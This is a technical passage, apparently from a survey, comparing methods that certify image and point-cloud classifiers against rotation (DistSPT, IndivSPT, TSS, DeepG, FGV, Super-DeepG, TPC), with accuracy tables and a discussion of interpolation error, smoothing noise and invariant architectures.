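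These methods offer different guarantees depending on how they obtain E. DistSPT has two versions. The first uses the training images to estimate a single E that holds for a stated share of all images, such as 99%. The second finds a separate E for each test image, using the unrotated original. Both show how often the classifier withstands rotation on images like those in the test set. The second is tighter, but it can't certify a new image that may already have been rotated.

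IndivSPT does certify such an image. It receives only the rotated version and computes which originals could have produced it. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of up to four original pixels, which limits the values those original pixels could have had. In one example, with an angle between 23° and 26°, one pixel of the original digit must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. IndivSPT then bounds the re-rotation error over all the possible originals. If the certificate succeeds, the rotated image has the same label as its unknown original. This guarantee is stronger, but E is larger because it must cover more possible images.

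The re-rotation error also explains why DistSPT certifies fewer images than the grid method of Li and colleagues. A finer grid reduces the distance to the nearest checked image, but the re-rotation error doesn't depend on a grid. More computation can tighten the bound E on that error, but it can't reduce the error itself. On CIFAR-10, E averaged 0.34 even after blurring and masking the images, while the bound on Li and colleagues' finest grid averaged 0.05. Fischer and colleagues therefore needed pixel noise of 0.3 instead of 0.05. Their E is larger partly because it also covers rounding to 8 bits.

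### The 2021 comparison

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared methods by their certified accuracy under rotation. TSS is their method, and "intervals" refers to an older tool that uses interval propagation.

| Images and angles | TSS | DeepG | Intervals | Semantify-NN | DistSPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4% | at most 85.8% (tested at ±30°) | at most 6.0% (tested at ±30°) | at most 92.48% | 82% |
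| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 20.2% | – | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | at most 49.37% | 22% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% | – | – | – | 16% (random attack only) |

TSS leads in every row, but the table compares whole systems, and not all of them used the same networks. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues smoothed a 110-layer network, but they ran DeepG and the interval tool on five-layer networks from the DeepG project. The model that Fischer and colleagues smoothed for CIFAR-10 labelled only 56% of unrotated images correctly in one of their tests, so no proof technique could have brought it close to 63.6%.

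The DeepG column also depends on computing time, because Li and colleagues adjusted DeepG's settings so that it spent about 1,000 seconds on each image. A range three times as wide then gets a third of the time per degree, which forces longer sub-intervals or looser bounds. The CIFAR-10 network may also not have been trained for ±30°, since the DeepG project's own test on these images stopped at ±10°. We therefore can't attribute the fall from 62.5% to 10.6% to the linear bounds alone. On MNIST, DeepG later reached 98% at ±30° with sub-intervals of 1°, so the 85.8% in the table is due to the settings used and is not a limit of the method.

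The Semantify-NN figures are upper bounds on certified accuracy, not measurements of it. The developers had reported only the average angle up to which they could certify an image, which was 46.24° on MNIST. Li and colleagues applied Markov's inequality to this average, which shows that at most 46.24/50 = 92.48% of images can be certified to 50° or more. The true share could be far lower. It would be zero, for example, if every image had a certified angle of exactly 46.24°.

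### Super-DeepG against FGV in 2026

Cohen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, with both verifiers on the same networks and the same graphics card. The networks in the first three rows were trained with CGT, so they suit FGV, while the other two were trained without it.

| Network and angles | FGV: sub-interval | Certified | Time | Super-DeepG: sub-interval | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
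| MNIST, CGT, ±30° | 0.25° | 94.2% | 0.002 s | 2° | 94.3% | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, CGT, ±10° | 0.0002° | 63.2% | 1.04 s | 0.0125° | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
| TinyImageNet, CGT, ±5° | 0.001° | 13.1% | 0.79 s | 0.08° | 13.0% | 1.28 s |
| CIFAR-10, DeepG's network, ±10° | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 s | 1° | 65% | 1.90 s |
| TinyImageNet, competition network, ±5° | 0.0002° | 10% | 10.90 s | 0.02° | 18% | 3.73 s |

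The percentages in the first three rows are nearly equal because Cohen and colleagues adjusted Super-DeepG's sub-intervals until its certified accuracy matched FGV's. Those rows therefore compare only speed and precision. FGV is 85 times as fast on MNIST, and the times on the other two datasets are close. Reaching the same accuracy with longer sub-intervals indicates greater precision, and on CIFAR-10 Super-DeepG's sub-intervals are 62.5 times as long as FGV's.

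Training matters more than either verifier's speed. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, the share of images FGV certified rose from 6% to 19% to 23% as the sub-intervals shrank from 0.002° to 0.00002°. Shrinking them another tenfold took 443 seconds per image and certified no more. Super-DeepG certified 65% in under two seconds.

In exact arithmetic, this plateau should not last. As a sub-interval shrinks, its pixel intervals shrink to single values and the bounds on the scores approach the true scores, so any image with a positive minimum margin would eventually pass. A plausible explanation for the plateau is limited numerical precision. A typical source point moves about half a millionth of a pixel over 0.000002°, which is less than single-precision arithmetic can resolve for coordinates near the edge of a 32 × 32 image. If FGV runs in single precision, shorter sub-intervals can't make its intervals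 narrower.

On the TinyImageNet competition network, FGV ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues tried sub-intervals shorter than 0.0002°. Super-DeepG's 18% on that network is a useful result for a network not trained against rotation, but it comes from only 100 images and rotations of at most 5° either way. It also can't be ranked against the 17.4% that Yang and colleagues reported for their larger network, because the networks and image sets differ.

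### How much of the loss comes from the proof?

Certified accuracy alone doesn't show how tight a method is, because a weak classifier keeps the figure low under any proof. The gap to empirical accuracy is more informative, because it is the most that a perfect proof could add. For TSS, the results were:

| Images and angles | Clean, undefended network | Clean, smoothed | Empirical, smoothed | Certified, smoothed |
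|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 98.6% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 88.6% | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 74.4% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

The empirical figures are the lowest under any attack. For CIFAR-10 at ±30° this was the random attack, and the stronger attacks left 69.4%.

On MNIST the certificate is nearly tight, with a gap of 0.8 percentage points between the share of images that survive every attack and the share that are certified. The gaps on CIFAR-10 are 5.8 and 5.6 points. On ImageNet the gap is 7.4 points, so about a fifth of the images that survive every attack have no certificate.

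Most of the accuracy loss on ImageNet occurs before the proof. Smoothing removes 28.2 points of clean accuracy, real or suspected failures under rotation remove another 8.4, and the proof removes the last 7.4. An attack leaves the undefended network with 37.0% accuracy, almost the same as the smoothed classifier's 37.8%, so for rotation alone, smoothing provides a proof on ImageNet but hardly any extra resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10 at ±30° it provides both, since the undefended network keeps only 21.4%. Smoothing also improves resistance on ImageNet when brightness changes of up to 20% are added to rotation. The undefended network then falls to 21.2%, while the smoothed classifier keeps 36.8%.

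The gap between empirical and certified accuracy tends to widen outside the range of angles used in training. Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model on rotations of up to 35° and then certified it for larger ones. At ±60°, its empirical accuracy was 46.8% and its certified accuracy was 37.4%, a gap of 9.4 points.

The comparison is less complete for the deterministic verifiers. Super-DeepG certifies every MNIST image that the network labels correctly at ±30°, so that result cannot be improved. On CIFAR-10 at ±10°, it certifies 65% of images, 9 points below the clean accuracy of 74%. Cohen and colleagues report no attack on that network, so the network may misclassify the remaining images under some rotation, or the verifier may have failed to prove that it doesn't. The sample of 100 images also gives a standard error of almost 5 points, which makes 65% hard to distinguish from the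 70.6% of TSS.

### Balls, colours and noise

A smoothing certificate is loose partly because it covers a ball around each grid image, although the rotated images lie on a curve. The radius formula assumes that the image moves straight towards the nearest possible decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and the image moves at an angle φ to that direction, it can travel r/cos φ before it crosses, which is 2r at φ = 60°. If the two directions were unrelated, cos φ would typically be about 1/47 for the 2,220 unmasked values of a CIFAR-10 image. Rotation probably isn't that harmless, since networks do fail under it, but the formula can't take its direction into account.

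The Lipschitz constant adds further slack because it is based on the worst-case colours along each source point's path. On the finest CIFAR-10 grid, the average bound on the interpolation error was 0.050, while the fitted true value was about 0.030. At σ = 0.05, the correct label needs a probability above Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 under the bound, but Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.73 would be enough under the fitted value. Images whose probability falls between these limits at some angle fail only because of the slack.

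Both losses shrink on a finer grid. As the spacing approaches zero, the radius needed for each ball also approaches zero, and the correct label needs only slightly more than half of the probability in the simpler radius formula. The remaining drawback is the extra computation, including more noisy copies where the vote is close.

Noise causes a different kind of loss, because it changes the classifier itself. Li and colleagues measured its effect at several levels:

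| Images, ±30° | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 82.0% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 78.6% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 72.2% | 59.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest noise level gives the best clean and certified accuracy. On ImageNet, the lowest level classifies 55.6% of images correctly but certifies few of them, presumably because the radii are too small to cover the interpolation error. A finer grid would reduce that error and allow more images to be certified at this level. If the ratio of certified to clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 then matched the present ratio at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy would rise from 30.4% to about 37%. Nobody has measured this, and a finer grid would make an already slow procedure slower.

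### Point clouds: rotation without interpolation

A point cloud is a list of positions in three-dimensional space, such as the echoes recorded by a laser scanner on a car. Rotating it multiplies each position by a matrix. The rotated points don't have to fit a pixel grid, so rotation needs no interpolation and loses no detail. Turning a cloud by 10° and then by 20° about the same axis gives exactly the same points as a single 30° turn.

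Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, use this property to smooth over the angle directly. Their classifier takes a majority vote over its predictions on randomly rotated copies of the cloud, and the radius formula gives the certified angle. With a standard deviation of 20°, a winning label with probability 0.99 is certified up to 20 · Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 46.5° in either direction. The proof needs one set of votes, at the cloud's original angle, and uses no grid, Lipschitz constant or pixel noise.

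This is the same theorem that Fischer and colleagues apply to images, but here the re-rotation error is zero. The difference between the two cases comes from interpolation. For CIFAR-10, each of the 50 random angles needs 15,000 noisy copies, and the base model has to tolerate that noise. When Fischer and colleagues ignored the re-rotation error and gave up the certificate, smoothing over the angle raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack from 26% to 85% at ±30°. The attack may have targeted the ordinary network, which would make the smoothed one look more robust than it is. Even so, the gap between 85% and the 22% that DistSPT certifies suggests that most of the difficulty lies in proving robustness despite interpolation.

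Even with exact rotation, Chu and colleagues return to checking samples of the possible rotations and bounding the error between them when the axis is free. They do this because the parameters no longer add when rotations are combined. For example, a rotation by 10° about one axis followed by 10° about another doesn't equal 20° about the axis halfway between them. They certify 69.2% of point clouds for any rotation within 10°. The parameters do add for twisting, which turns each point by an angle proportional to its height. For twists within ±20°, they certify 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for DeepG3D, a deterministic method with linear bounds.

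### Classifiers that ignore rotation by design

An invariant classifier gives the same scores however its input is rotated. Such a classifier is easy to build for point clouds, because rotation doesn't change the distances between points. A network that uses only those distances gives a cloud the same label at every angle, and proving this requires no computation for individual clouds.

For square images, exact invariance is easy only for quarter turns, which map the pixel grid onto itself and so need no interpolation. Averaging a network's scores over the four quarter turns of an image makes the averaged scores invariant to them. An equivariant network gets the same invariance from its layers. Its internal features turn with the image, and the last layer discards their orientation.

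With bilinear interpolation and a circular mask, this invariance can extend a grid certificate for angles between −45° and 45° to the full circle, because rotating an image by θ + 90° gives exactly the same result as rotating it by θ and then by a quarter turn. At the grid spacing used for CIFAR-10, this would reduce the number of angles from 10,000 to about 2,500. But averaging runs the network four times for every image, which cancels the saving.

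At angles between quarter turns, interpolation changes the pixel values, so exact invariance is lost. A network designed for finer rotations may have a flatter margin curve, but a certificate still needs a proven bound on how much the margin can vary, and the architecture helps only if it lowers that bound.

Singhal et al. and Lindner et al. study canonicalisation, which turns the input to a preferred orientation before classifying it. This can improve accuracy without retraining. But the chosen orientation can switch suddenly when two candidates score almost the same, so the margin may jump and have no Lipschitz constant. Smoothing could still certify the combined system, because it works with any base model, but it would have to repeat the search for an orientation on every noisy copy.

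Full rotation invariance is also sometimes the wrong goal, because a fully invariant classifier must give a 6 and a 9 the same label when one is the other turned upside down.
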